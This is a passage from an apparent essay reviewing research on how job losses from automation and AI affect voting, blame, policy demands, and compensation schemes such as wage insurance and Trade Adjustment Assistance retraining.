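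Across 13 Western European countries, people more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right. Support was about 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure than at the 25th, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers worked. Average support was around 5%. Exposed people also moved towards the radical left, but less strongly, according to PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*. Stanig, one of the researchers, suspects that so much of the discontent went to the right partly because trade unions have declined, though the team had not yet tested this.

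In an earlier version of the study, Anelli and colleagues found that exposed people were also less satisfied with democracy and felt they had less influence over politics. This resembles the loss of agency that Wooldridge expects from AI.

The method usefully includes people who never got the job, but it does not record whether anyone lost one. Two men of the same age, education and region would get much the same score, even if a robot had replaced one and the other had been promoted. The result is therefore better evidence about the kinds of people automation threatens than about the effect of displacement itself.

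### People without work often stop voting

Following the same people over time is the best way to find out what job loss does to them. *The Declining Middle* (Kurer 2020) used repeated interviews with the same people in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. It found that routine workers, including clerks, who kept their threatened jobs were particularly likely to vote for right-wing populist parties, whereas those who became unemployed tended to abstain.

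*Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace*, a research review by Gallego and Kurer (2022), describes similar evidence from people's finances. In a study of Western Europe, people at high risk of automation were more likely to vote for the populist right if they were "just about managing" on their income. Among people who already found it hard to get by, the risk of automation made no such difference.

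Unemployed people may not vote because they have lost daily contact with colleagues who talk about politics, have more urgent problems, or doubt that any party will help. Gallego and Kurer say researchers still know little about when technological change leads people to abstain and when it leads them to vote for populists.

The claims analyst doesn't fit neatly into either group. She was unemployed for seven months, but by the next election she has a steady wage as a hotel clerk. Evidence that unemployed people abstain may describe her much better in the first year than in the fourth. Most displaced workers find another job, so whether and how people in her position vote matters a great deal, but few studies examine them separately.

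### Wanting different policies

Losing a job can change what people want from government more clearly than their party affiliation. In a 2013 study, the political scientist Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans repeatedly over four years, before and after the financial crisis. People who lost their jobs became much more supportive of welfare spending, and the shift was larger among Republicans than Democrats. But it mostly disappeared once people's employment situation improved.

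Margalit's design is much stronger than a regional comparison, because each person's earlier answers show what they thought before the layoff. The finding that views return to normal suggests that even a large number of displaced workers might never form a lasting bloc. If 100,000 people lose jobs each month and each supports higher benefits for six months, about 600,000 hold that view at any one time, but the group is completely replaced every six months. An occupation that shrinks for a decade might produce longer-lasting opinions, especially if its workers found only worse jobs. The finding doesn't show whether views return to normal among people who take worse jobs as well as among those who find good ones.

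Trade shocks in Europe helped the radical right, even though support for welfare spending should help left-wing parties. Colantone and Stanig point out that many right-wing parties combine low taxes and limited government at home with protection from foreign competition. A worker who no longer trusts the government to share the gains from trade may prefer a party that promises to block trade. Voters also have to choose a whole set of policies at once, so someone who wants higher benefits and fewer imports may vote for a party that offers only fewer imports.

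The two findings also concern different groups. Margalit followed people who had lost their own jobs, while the trade studies measured everyone in a region. Displaced workers may well want more welfare spending while their neighbours, who still pay taxes and fear for their town, move to the right.

### Lost income or lost status

Researchers offer two main explanations for these political effects. The first is that people react to having less money. The second is that they react to losing social status, meaning how their work and income rank against other people's and how much respect they get as a result.

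In occupational downgrading, it matters whether workers lose pay, status or both. Suppose three claims analysts each earn $68,000. One moves to an insurer that pays $50,000 for the same work. Another becomes a hotel clerk, also earning $50,000. The third keeps her job and pay, but software now makes the decisions that used to need her judgement, and nobody in her department expects promotion any more.

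If income is what matters, the hotel clerk and the analyst at the lower-paying insurer should react equally, and the third analyst hardly at all. If status matters, the clerk should react more strongly than the analyst at the lower-paying insurer, because she has also lost her profession. The third analyst might react too, despite losing no income. A direct test would compare displaced workers who took the same pay cut but differed in whether they had changed occupation. Regional studies can't make this comparison, and studies of individuals mostly compare other groups.

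Occupational downgrading, when measured by average pay, doesn't always mean a loss of status. A sales manager who becomes a primary-school teacher may earn much less but feel more respected.

Several findings favour status as the explanation. Kurer concludes that the radical right gains from people who see themselves falling behind others, not from those who become poor. *Who is left behind* separates falling behind from becoming poorer by measuring each person's rank in the income distribution as well as changes in their finances. For example, someone whose income stays at $50,000 after inflation hasn't become poorer, but she may fall from the 55th percentile to the 48th if other people's incomes rise. The study found that this kind of relative loss drove support for the populist radical right.

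The threat of job loss may be enough to change political behaviour. Equitable Growth's *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties* describes research which found that the risk of unemployment increased support for the far right, while hardship itself did not. A partner's risk also increased support, even among people whose own jobs were fairly safe. A nurse married to a claims analyst could therefore react politically to the threat AI poses to her spouse's job, even though it doesn't threaten her own.

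Economic and cultural explanations may also be parts of the same process. Hays, Lim and Spoon (2019) found that import shocks raised support for right-wing populists by increasing hostility to immigrants. They found no evidence that the shocks did so by making people worry about the economy. If that is right, an economic loss can change how people vote even when they would name a different concern.

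But status can't be the whole explanation. Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to robots still predicted support for the radical right after they controlled for people's sense that their status was threatened and their views on immigration and tradition. Surveys measure status imperfectly, so the remaining link may still partly reflect it. Margalit's finding fits the income explanation better, since people's views on welfare changed when they lost a job and changed back when their situation improved.

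Kurer's results also give reason to doubt that displaced workers will lead a revolt. In an earlier version of the analysis, support for right-wing populists faded once people left routine work, whether they moved up or down. The claims analyst may have been more open to a radical party in her last anxious year at the insurer than she is at the hotel. If so, AI could produce a backlash mainly among people who still have office jobs, and counts of displaced workers would predict it poorly.

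### Disappointed expectations and blocked careers

People can also compare their lives with what they grew up expecting. Kurer and van Staalduinen (2022), in *Disappointed Expectations*, call the gap status discordance:

status discordance = expected status − achieved status

One study found that voters in Germany were less likely to support mainstream parties if their occupational status had fallen short of expectations. It used a long-running household survey to predict each person's expected status from their parents' background and their own childhood. Discordance is the gap between that expected status and the person's actual status. If a lawyer's daughter could have expected an occupation that scores 70 on a status scale but works in one that scores 50, her discordance is 20. A cleaner's daughter in the same job might have expected 40, which would put her 10 points ahead.

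Under this account, two people with the same job and salary can have quite different politics. It also applies to graduates whom nobody hires, because they can have expectations about a job they have never held. PoliSciData's *Downward Mobility Drives Far-Right Support Across Europe* summarises a study of 11 countries by Alan Jacobs and Mark Kayser, who likewise link far-right voting to having a lower occupational position than one's parents. If AI removes junior professional jobs, the children of professionals could fall furthest by this measure.

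Technology can disappoint people who keep their jobs by removing the better jobs they hoped to move into. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 18 million American résumés to estimate the "career value" of each occupation in each area. Career value is the lifetime earnings a worker can expect, counting the chances of moving to other occupations and giving less weight to money earned later.

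Suppose an analyst at an insurance company earns $60,000 and has a 40% chance of becoming a manager on $90,000 within five years. Her expected pay in five years is 0.4 × $90,000 + 0.6 × $60,000 = $72,000. If the company halves the number of managers and her chance falls to 20%, her expected pay falls to $66,000, even though her current salary hasn't changed.

Petrova and colleagues found that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered local career values by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the fall, and fewer moves into better-paid occupations accounted for the rest. Graduates lost about as much as other workers. People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most, probably because they had invested heavily in one line of work and had less time to start another.

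They then found that Donald Trump's vote share in 2016 was about 0.67 percentage points higher where career values had fallen by one standard deviation more, after controlling for the Republican share in 2012. To rule out purely local causes, they predicted each area's career values from the same occupations in distant parts of the country.

Career values can fall for many reasons besides robots, so this doesn't measure the effect of robots on votes. A national decline in an occupation could also affect politics in ways unrelated to careers, and Petrova and colleagues are cautious about claiming cause and effect. The finding still suggests that slower promotion could have political effects even if AI layoffs remain rare. It also fits both explanations, since people whose careers are blocked lose future income as well as status.

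### People who gain from technology vote too

New technology can cause a backlash among workers who lose from it while increasing support for the government among those who gain. Gallego and Kurer describe a British study, by Gallego and others, that followed workers in industries that invested heavily in computers and communications technology. These workers' wages rose gradually, and they became more likely to vote for the governing party, especially when it was the Conservatives. In Germany, Kurer and a colleague found that regions with more robots and computers lost routine jobs but gained more jobs in services and skilled office work. People in these occupations tend to have progressive views, so the change in who lived and worked in these regions may have helped the left more than the populists.

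Gallego and Kurer conclude that technological change may cause less electoral backlash than commonly assumed, because it has created more winners than losers. But those winners were largely educated office workers. If AI takes their jobs or stops their promotions, some of these former supporters of the status quo could turn against it. AI's effect on elections would then depend heavily on whether it produces a comparable group of winners.

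### German voters from 1930 to 1933

The Nazi party won 18% of the vote in Germany's election of September 1930 and 44% in March 1933, during a deep depression. Earlier research reviewed in *Climate of Hate*, a study of the far right in present-day Germany, gives a more complicated picture than the common account of a revolt by the ruined middle class or the unemployed. Some of this research linked unemployment to votes for both the Nazis and the Communists in 1932, while other research found the link in the elections of 1932 and 1933 but not in 1930.

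Nobody surveyed these voters, so historians must infer from local results how each group voted. Sometimes arithmetic narrows the possibilities. If 20 of a district's 100 voters were unemployed and the Nazis won 90 votes, at most 80 of those votes came from people with work, so at least 10 of the unemployed must have voted Nazi. In most districts the possible range is much wider, and researchers need statistical assumptions to narrow it.

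In a 2008 study, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues used such methods to estimate how occupational groups had voted. They found that unemployed people, and workers at high risk of unemployment, turned disproportionately to the Communists. The Nazis gained most among people hurt by the depression but unlikely to become unemployed, such as shopkeepers, small farmers and other self-employed people on low incomes.

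The German pattern resembles Kurer's finding that people who keep a threatened position are more drawn to the radical right than people who have lost theirs. Status could explain it, since a struggling shopkeeper still had a social position to defend. But King and colleagues explain it by economic interest. The Nazis promised to protect small property owners, while the Communists appealed to people who had no property or work and threatened those who did. The German case therefore doesn't show whether income or status matters more.

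Depression-era Germany is a poor basis for a forecast about AI because it had mass unemployment, a young and weak democracy, and two large parties that wanted to abolish democracy. Comparing groups that lived through the same depression is more useful. Shopkeepers and unemployed labourers both suffered, but they moved towards opposite parties, much as American voters later moved in different directions after the same trade shock.

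## Whether workers blame AI, and what they ask for

Someone who loses a job to AI is unlikely to ask the government to restrict AI unless she thinks AI was responsible. Suppose the claims analyst's insurer installed its AI system in the same year it moved some work to Manila. She may want a tax on offshoring if she blames the Manila office, or fewer work visas if she blames immigrants. If she blames the insurer's managers, she may join a union, and if she blames the government, she may simply vote for the opposition. The form a backlash takes therefore depends heavily on whom workers blame, even when the loss is the same.

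Workers who blame AI for the loss of their jobs may still want different things. One might think that nobody could have stopped software from taking her job, and that the government owes her a training course.

### Blaming foreigners for automation

Americans threatened by automation have tended to oppose trade and immigration rather than automation itself. In a 2016 national election survey, workers in occupations at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free-trade agreements and to want less immigration. This held after controlling for education, income, party and imports in their industry, and also among people such as teachers and waiters, whose jobs imports barely threaten. Only three of 3,650 answers to a question about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

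The usual explanation is that workers blame the wrong cause, partly because politicians encourage them to. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021), in *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, counted at least 528 tweets by Donald Trump up to April 2020 that contained the words "trade" or "tariff", and 29 that mentioned automation, robots or technology. A factory that moves abroad is also easier to notice than one that gradually replaces its workers with machines.

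In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, people kept their views on immigration and trade after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). This suggests that a lack of knowledge about automation is not the only reason people blame foreigners. The information also did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

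Information may matter more to people who have lost a job. In another American experiment, respondents who said that robots or foreign competition had displaced them were more likely than others to support nationalist policies. The difference disappeared among respondents who were told what had caused the job losses described in the survey.

People can also know that technology is the cause and still ask for limits on foreigners. An analyst who thinks AI is unstoppable, for example, may still want fewer people competing for the jobs that remain. Americans generally like technology, and Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues from a survey experiment that they respond to its threat by supporting policies against outsiders instead of limits on technology, because they expect those policies to improve wages and job prospects.

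Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc offer a related explanation in *Why Different Economic Shocks Have Different Political Effects*. They argue that people care about which groups gain and lose. Offshoring, unlike automation, has an identifiable foreign group of winners.

### Limits or benefits

Chaudoin and Mangini's own explanation is a model that doesn't require voters to be wrong about anything. A citizen can respond to job losses by limiting the cause, giving money to the losers, or both. The more she gets of one, the less she needs of the other. She is also, to some degree, an economic nationalist, meaning she wants her country to import less and export more.

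A tariff appeals to her because it protects jobs and cuts imports. A limit on automation also protects jobs, but in the United States it holds back an industry in which her country leads. She therefore prefers to let American automation continue and pay the people it displaces.

In the autumn of 2020, Chaudoin and Mangini had 3,154 Americans read an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. The article had four versions, each giving a different cause for the layoffs. Respondents then rated three policies from 0 to 100: higher unemployment benefits, tariffs on cars, and rules limiting a company's ability to replace workers with automation.

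The researchers divided each rating by the person's total. For example, someone who rated benefits 60, tariffs 50 and limits on automation 40 gave them 40%, 33% and 27% of her support. The table shows the estimated average shares for people surveyed in October.

| Cause of the layoffs | Benefits | Tariffs | Limits on automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation by American firms | 39.5% | 32.3% | 28.2% |
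| Automation by foreign firms | 37.4% | 32.0% | 30.5% |
| Jobs moved to another state | 37.7% | 32.8% | 29.4% |
| Jobs moved abroad | 36.4% | 33.8% | 29.8% |

As the model predicts, benefits received their largest share of support when American firms had developed the technology. When the technology was foreign, about two points of support shifted from benefits to limits on automation. These differences are small, and benefits received the most support whatever the cause of the job loss. Total support varied more clearly: moving jobs abroad raised the combined rating by about 10 points out of 300 compared with moving them to another state, while neither kind of automation raised it.

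Chaudoin and Mangini take the results as a sign that misattribution isn't the full explanation, because every article stated the cause plainly. But at the end of the survey, only 63% of respondents could pick out the main cause of the layoffs they had read about.

The model implies that if Americans began losing jobs to Chinese AI systems, nationalists would have less reason to hold back and might demand limits that also applied to American companies. In countries with no leading AI industry to protect, demand for limits could be stronger from the start.

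### Why AI might attract more blame

AI's products, companies and executives are famous, whereas few factory workers could have named the company that made the robots. One of those executives, Amodei, has publicly predicted heavy job losses, and many employers have named AI as the reason for layoffs. The claims analyst may even have spent her last months checking the decisions of the system that replaced her, so she would know AI had taken her job without hearing it from a politician.

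AI also has identifiable winners, the people who own and run AI companies. Most of them are not foreign, so they only partly fit the theory of Baccini and colleagues.

Daily contact with AI could instead reduce blame. *Rage Against the Machine?* found that people who had received help from generative AI did not feel more at risk. They saw more benefits for themselves and for society, and were less willing to limit its use. Getting help with a task is very different from being replaced, so this finding applies better to the analysts the insurer keeps than to those it dismisses. But the insurer may keep many more analysts than it dismisses.

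### Survey experiments on AI and policy

When surveys describe workers losing jobs to new technology, people mostly ask for retraining. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. Everyone read about a firm that was introducing productivity-improving computer technology, but they learned different things about its effects:

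- One group read only about lost jobs and wages.
- Another read that there would be some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices, with no figures.
- A third saw tables of specific changes in prices, jobs and wages.

People who heard about the benefits thought the firm's decision was fairer, and vague descriptions of the benefits persuaded them more than figures did. Among those who saw figures, prices mattered most, and a cut of 20% to 50% made people much more likely to call the decision fair. If AI made insurance noticeably cheaper, many policyholders might therefore forgive the layoffs.

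None of this changed which policies people wanted. All three groups put retraining first, and limits on trade and on skilled immigration last. The experiment shows that learning about automation's benefits doesn't change policy preferences, but it can't show whether learning about automation itself does, because every group read about it.

*The Coming AI Backlash* reports a later experiment in which Magistro and colleagues compared responses to AI and offshoring among about 6,000 Americans and Canadians. They wrote 81 scenarios with different effects on jobs and prices. In one, AI halved the price of smartphones, eliminated a quarter of factory jobs and created 25% more jobs in data science. Each person saw four scenarios, either all about AI or all about offshoring, and said whether they supported retraining, a larger safety net, trade barriers, immigration limits and regulation of the change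 they had read about.

Retraining was again the most popular choice, followed by regulation and then a larger safety net, according to Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree*. Supporters of different parties agreed on retraining, but they may have meant different things by it. Magistro points out that retraining can mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. Learning to use AI would be of little use to a claims analyst whom no insurer wants to hire.

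The popularity of regulation partly supports the idea that AI layoffs lead to demands for restriction, but supporting regulation doesn't necessarily win elections. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) cites another experiment by members of the same team, in which offshoring increased support for candidates who promised to protect workers, but automation and AI did not have the same effect.

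The averages also hide two groups with very different expectations of AI. Borwein, Magistro, Alvarez and two co-authors identified them using a statistical method that sorts people by their patterns of answers. "Complementers" expect AI to make workers more productive, create jobs and lower prices, while "substituters" expect it to replace workers and leave consumers worse off.

Complementers tend to favour retraining, education and social insurance. Substituters are more likely to support policies that delay job loss, such as taxes on firms that replace people with machines. They are also more likely to want limits on immigration, even though they see AI as the threat and such limits wouldn't affect it.

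In these data, complementers lean liberal and substituters lean conservative, though Magistro told Northeastern University that opinions are still very malleable. Dolan (2026) reports in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that politicians could easily exploit the division.

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that earlier dates made respondents slightly more anxious about their jobs, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or how much they supported retraining and other government help.

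### From opinions to petitions

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Most read a statement by a fictional politician that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about automation and AI. Because answering a survey takes little effort, the researchers also gave people something to sign.

Among people who read no statement, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement increased demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one reduced it by 2.6. Respondents could then choose a petition that matched one of the three statements and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

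About 43% said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% of the sample did. Just over half of the signers chose the balanced petition and 36% chose the pessimistic one. So about 1% of respondents signed the pessimistic petition, which focused on protecting workers from the technology.

The statements also made people less willing to sign overall. Those who read an optimistic or balanced one were about 3 percentage points less likely to offer to sign. Battiston and colleagues think politicians had avoided the subject partly because talking about AI didn't mobilise people, even though the public was concerned. But the survey took place well before the AI layoffs of 2026, and it tested speeches on the general public rather than on workers under threat.

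### Exposure, fear and loss

Studies of AI and political views seem to contradict each other, partly because they cover people in different situations. Two years before her layoff, the claims analyst had high AI exposure but may have expected the software to earn her a raise. She became afraid when the insurer announced a review of her department, and then she lost her job. Her politics could have been different at each stage, and a study that recorded only her occupation would not have distinguished the first two stages.

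In Western Europe, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right, and more likely to support the mainstream right. This is what one would expect of people who think AI will raise their pay.

In American elections, AI adoption is instead associated with gains for the left. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, used millions of job adverts to measure AI jobs' share of labour demand in each county. Where this share was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote rose by an extra 3.4 percentage points between 2020 and 2024. They think moderate voters rewarded the party in power for a strong local economy, and that new jobs attracted graduates, who lean Democratic.

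That effect is very large, given that one standard deviation was only about 0.1% of vacancies, and it is much larger than the effect of Chinese imports on presidential votes. Antoniades and colleagues controlled for robots, imports, the pandemic and other factors, but places that attract AI jobs may differ in ways that these controls miss. The study also measures jobs that AI creates, so even if its finding is right, it may give no indication of how people vote when AI eliminates jobs.

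**Worse prospects.** In *From Aspiration to Disillusion?*, Inglese (2025) studied British students and graduates, who more closely resemble the people firms no longer hire. For each of 18 fields of study, Inglese identified the occupations its graduates usually enter, how exposed those occupations are to AI, and how their vacancies changed after ChatGPT came out. Inglese then used the British Election Study, which surveys the same people repeatedly, to track how the students' and graduates' views changed.

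Students in more threatened fields moved slightly towards redistribution and the left. Inglese used two kinds of statistical model, each with three measures of exposure. In the largest estimate, support for redistribution rose by 0.026 points more on a five-point scale in a field that was one standard deviation more exposed, equivalent to about one person in 40 moving up one step. Effects on voting were weak. Only one of the six estimates for Labour showed a clear gain, of about one percentage point, and none did for Reform UK, the populist right party.

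This is nowhere near a revolt, but the data end in 2024, when few graduates could have known how AI would affect their field.

*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that most workers thought new technology at work was a good thing, and few wanted to slow it down. Workers who worried about it were more inclined to want it slowed down, but the paper found little evidence that they wanted more compensation.

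Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and others that showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected workers' support for AI regulation and for a tax on automation, but not for redistribution.

Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, found that telling American workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs to automation did change how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. The results may differ because a percentage makes people think about lost income while a video makes them think about the machine, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

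These studies also differ from Chaudoin and Mangini's, in which domestic automation led people to favour benefits. Chaudoin and Mangini asked the general public about car workers in Michigan, and people may be willing to compensate strangers but want the government to protect their own jobs. If so, people would demand compensation when AI displaced a few occupations, but restrictions when it made most office workers fear for their jobs.

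Fear can also affect how people see politics in general. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2025), in *Perceiving AI as labour-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found that Europeans who think AI replaces jobs tend to be less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology. Their lower engagement could weaken a campaign to regulate AI.

Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age people in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* and sorted workers by what they mainly value in their job. Of these workers, 26% work mainly for the pay and benefits. The rest care more about purpose, company or status.

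People who work for the money started with the most negative view of AI's political effects. But among workers who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those with other motives showed the sharpest rise in pessimism about politics and in the belief that the system is "rigged". This fits the argument that people react to losing status and not just income. It is only a correlation, though, and people who already distrust the system may be more likely to expect harm from AI.

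None of these studies follows office workers whom AI has displaced, because there have been too few for an ordinary survey to reach. We therefore don't know whether they blame AI more than earlier workers blamed robots. The evidence on fear suggests that some will blame AI, though the evidence on automation suggests that many will blame something else.

### Which rules the public wants

The general public already wants AI regulation, whether or not displaced workers demand it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany, in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of hypothetical proposals that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

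People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, where 50% would mean the feature made no difference. This gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. In the United States, people preferred safety and government rules but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

People preferred safety just as clearly when the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, but here they had no clear preference between government rules and self-regulation by companies. This counts against the claim that job losses will lead to new laws, because a company that writes its own rules is unlikely to forbid itself from cutting staff.

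Support for regulation also did not vary by occupation. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest this is because worries about job loss are widely shared. But people may instead want regulation mainly for reasons unrelated to their jobs. A voter who wants "safety" might mean protection from accidents, surveillance or weapons, and may not object to an insurer replacing its analysts with AI.

Polls that ask directly about jobs find a lot of worry. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports a survey of just over 2,500 working-class American voters, in which 73% were worried that AI would lead to job losses in the country and 62% that it would affect them or people close to them. The poll's sponsor, Working Families Power, is a progressive campaign group with an interest in the result, but the figures are not far from the 66% that Battiston and colleagues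 found in a broader sample.

Party loyalty may increasingly shape who feels threatened by AI. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026), which uses a regular Gallup survey of American workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference arose because Democrats hold more of the jobs in which people use AI, and it disappeared once the analysis allowed for education.

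Until the end of 2025, Democrats and Republicans saw about the same risk of losing their jobs to AI. By early 2026 a gap of 4.2 percentage points had opened, and differences in education and occupation did not explain it. The gap is small and recent, but if it widens, two analysts laid off by the same insurer on the same day could blame different things depending on which party they support.

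## Compensating displaced workers

Displaced workers would have less reason to demand limits on AI if the people who gain from it compensated them. This argument comes from debates about trade. Suppose cheap imports save shoppers $100 million a year and cost furniture workers $40 million. The shoppers could repay the workers in full and still be $60 million better off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting such a change as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do (Hyman 2018, *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*).

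A payment gives furniture workers a reason to support trade only if they receive it. In 1962 President Kennedy proposed Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme that would pay such workers. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists TAA's goals as easing the transition, compensating the injury, and reducing, or "bleeding", political pressure for protectionism.

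For the argument to hold, the support has to leave workers better off and also change how they or their neighbours vote, or what they demand. Researchers can test these two effects separately. A programme could have the first without the second, for instance if workers took the money and still blamed imports.

### How wage insurance works

Unemployment benefits stop when someone finds a job. Wage insurance starts then, and pays part of the difference if the new job pays less than the old one. Suppose a 55-year-old loses a $60,000 job, finds one at $45,000, and receives half the gap for two years. The gap is $15,000, so she gets $7,500 a year on top of her new salary. In general,

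total pay = w + φ(w₀ − w), if w is less than w₀

where w₀ is the old salary, w is the new one and φ is the share of the gap that the scheme pays. With φ at one half and an old salary of $60,000:

| New salary | Subsidy | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $15,000 | $45,000 |
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| $45,000 | $7,500 | $52,500 |
| $55,000 | $2,500 | $57,500 |

The wage insurance subsidy is largest for the worst-paid jobs, so people become more willing to take them. Someone who would otherwise refuse anything under $50,000 might accept a job at $40,000. She also has more reason to search hard, because the subsidy makes most offers worth more to her. Private insurers don't sell wage insurance, possibly because the people most eager to buy it would be those who already suspect they are about to lose their jobs.

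The United States ran a wage insurance scheme within Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid $50,000 or less. It paid up to half the gap between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a $10,000 limit. An eligible worker whose pay fell by $15,000 a year would reach that limit after 16 months. If her pay stayed that much lower for ten years, she would lose $150,000, and the scheme would replace about 7% of it. Payments this small can't make up for a lasting move into a lower-paid occupation, so most of the scheme's benefit would have to come from getting people back to work sooner.

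### What happened at age 50

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the minimum age of 50 to test the effect of wage insurance. Workers laid off just after turning 50 should be much like those laid off a little younger, except that only the older group could count on the insurance. The researchers linked petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to payroll records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms.

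But other rules also change at 50. Disability insurance becomes easier to get, which draws some people out of work. To remove that effect, the researchers subtracted the change in employment at 50 among workers whose petitions the government had refused, who faced the same disability rules but couldn't get wage insurance. For example, if employment is 8 points higher just above age 50 among approved workers and 3 points lower among refused ones, the estimated effect of wage insurance is 8 − (−3) = 11 points.

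Workers eligible for the subsidy were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years than workers just too young to qualify. The difference disappeared after four years, probably in part because the younger workers had found jobs too. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more in total, not counting the subsidy, a gain of roughly 26% over the younger workers' earnings of about $68,600.

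Most of it came from eligible workers spending about 1.26 fewer quarters out of work over the four years. They did not end up in noticeably worse jobs, which had been the main worry about the policy. They also weren't more likely to change industry, although supporters had hoped the subsidy would help people move into growing ones. Fallick and colleagues also found that people who find work quickly lose much less, but this result is stronger evidence that speed itself matters, because eligibility depended on workers' birthdays.

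The scheme also seems to have saved the government money. Hyman, Kovak and Leive estimate that the subsidy cost about $2,970 per eligible worker, including those who never claimed it, and that administration cost about $149. Extra tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits came to $10,818, for a net saving of about $7,700.

A larger scheme might save less than TAA, which allowed people to draw unemployment benefits for far longer than the usual 26 weeks, so getting them back to work early avoided a lot of spending. If a claims analyst's benefits have already run out, the government saves nothing in benefits when she finds a job in her eighth month of unemployment. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024) acknowledges that employers might also offer lower wages if they knew that many applicants would receive a subsidy. That wasn't a concern with TAA, because fewer than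 0.3% of people filing new claims for unemployment benefits were eligible.

Results abroad were weaker. A Canadian trial paid 75% of the gap between workers' old and new earnings but had modest effects, and few people used a German scheme. Both had awkward conditions. The Canadian trial required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, a deadline that over 30% of the eligible Americans who found work would have missed.

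### Does retraining work?

Most TAA money went on training and on benefits for people in training. Comparing trainees with everyone else would be misleading, because the people who enrol may be more determined or may have worse prospects. Hyman avoided this problem by using differences between the government investigators who decided whether imports or offshoring had caused a layoff. Some approved petitions more readily than others, and the department assigned cases mainly by workload. Two groups laid off from similar factories could therefore get different decisions because different investigators handled their petitions.

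Hyman followed about 300,000 workers. Those who took the aid gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who didn't retrain. About a third of the gain came from higher wages, and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, the aid also made people about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

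By the tenth year, however, the trained workers earned no more per year than the others. Hyman thinks their new skills had gone out of date, rather than that the other workers had caught up, because the gains faded only in states where training was short, and 62% of the programmes led to vocational qualifications that take less time than a typical college degree. The aid cost about $25,000 a year for two years. Hyman estimates a rate of return between 0% and 9.1%, and considers this a lower bound.

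*Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012), an official evaluation, was much less favourable. It compared participants with similar people claiming ordinary unemployment benefits and found little improvement in employment. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* relied on it to argue that the programme was costly and ineffective and that Congress should let it expire. But many trainees finished their courses during the financial crisis, while the comparison group had looked for work before it, and the study followed people for only four years. Hyman's method handles differences between the groups better, although it mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, where the choice of investigator affected the decision.

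How much retraining raises earnings also depends heavily on what people study. In *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) examined 65,000 workers who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s, about 15% of whom completed a community college course. A year of courses raised men's earnings by about 9% and women's by about 13%. The gains were 14% and 29% for more quantitative subjects, and small or negative for other subjects.

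Those are good returns on education, but they don't offset a loss of 20% or more. For a worker whose pay falls from $30,000 to $25,000, Jacobson and colleagues calculate that restoring the lost $5,000 would take an investment of over $70,000, including pay given up during training. Typical public programmes spent about $3,000 or less per person. Spending more might bring diminishing returns, because those who now enrol tend to be the people who expect to benefit most.

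### Choosing what to train for

Retraining pays off only if the gain lasts long enough to cover its cost. Jacobson and colleagues express this as

net gain = δ × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᴺ) / r − C

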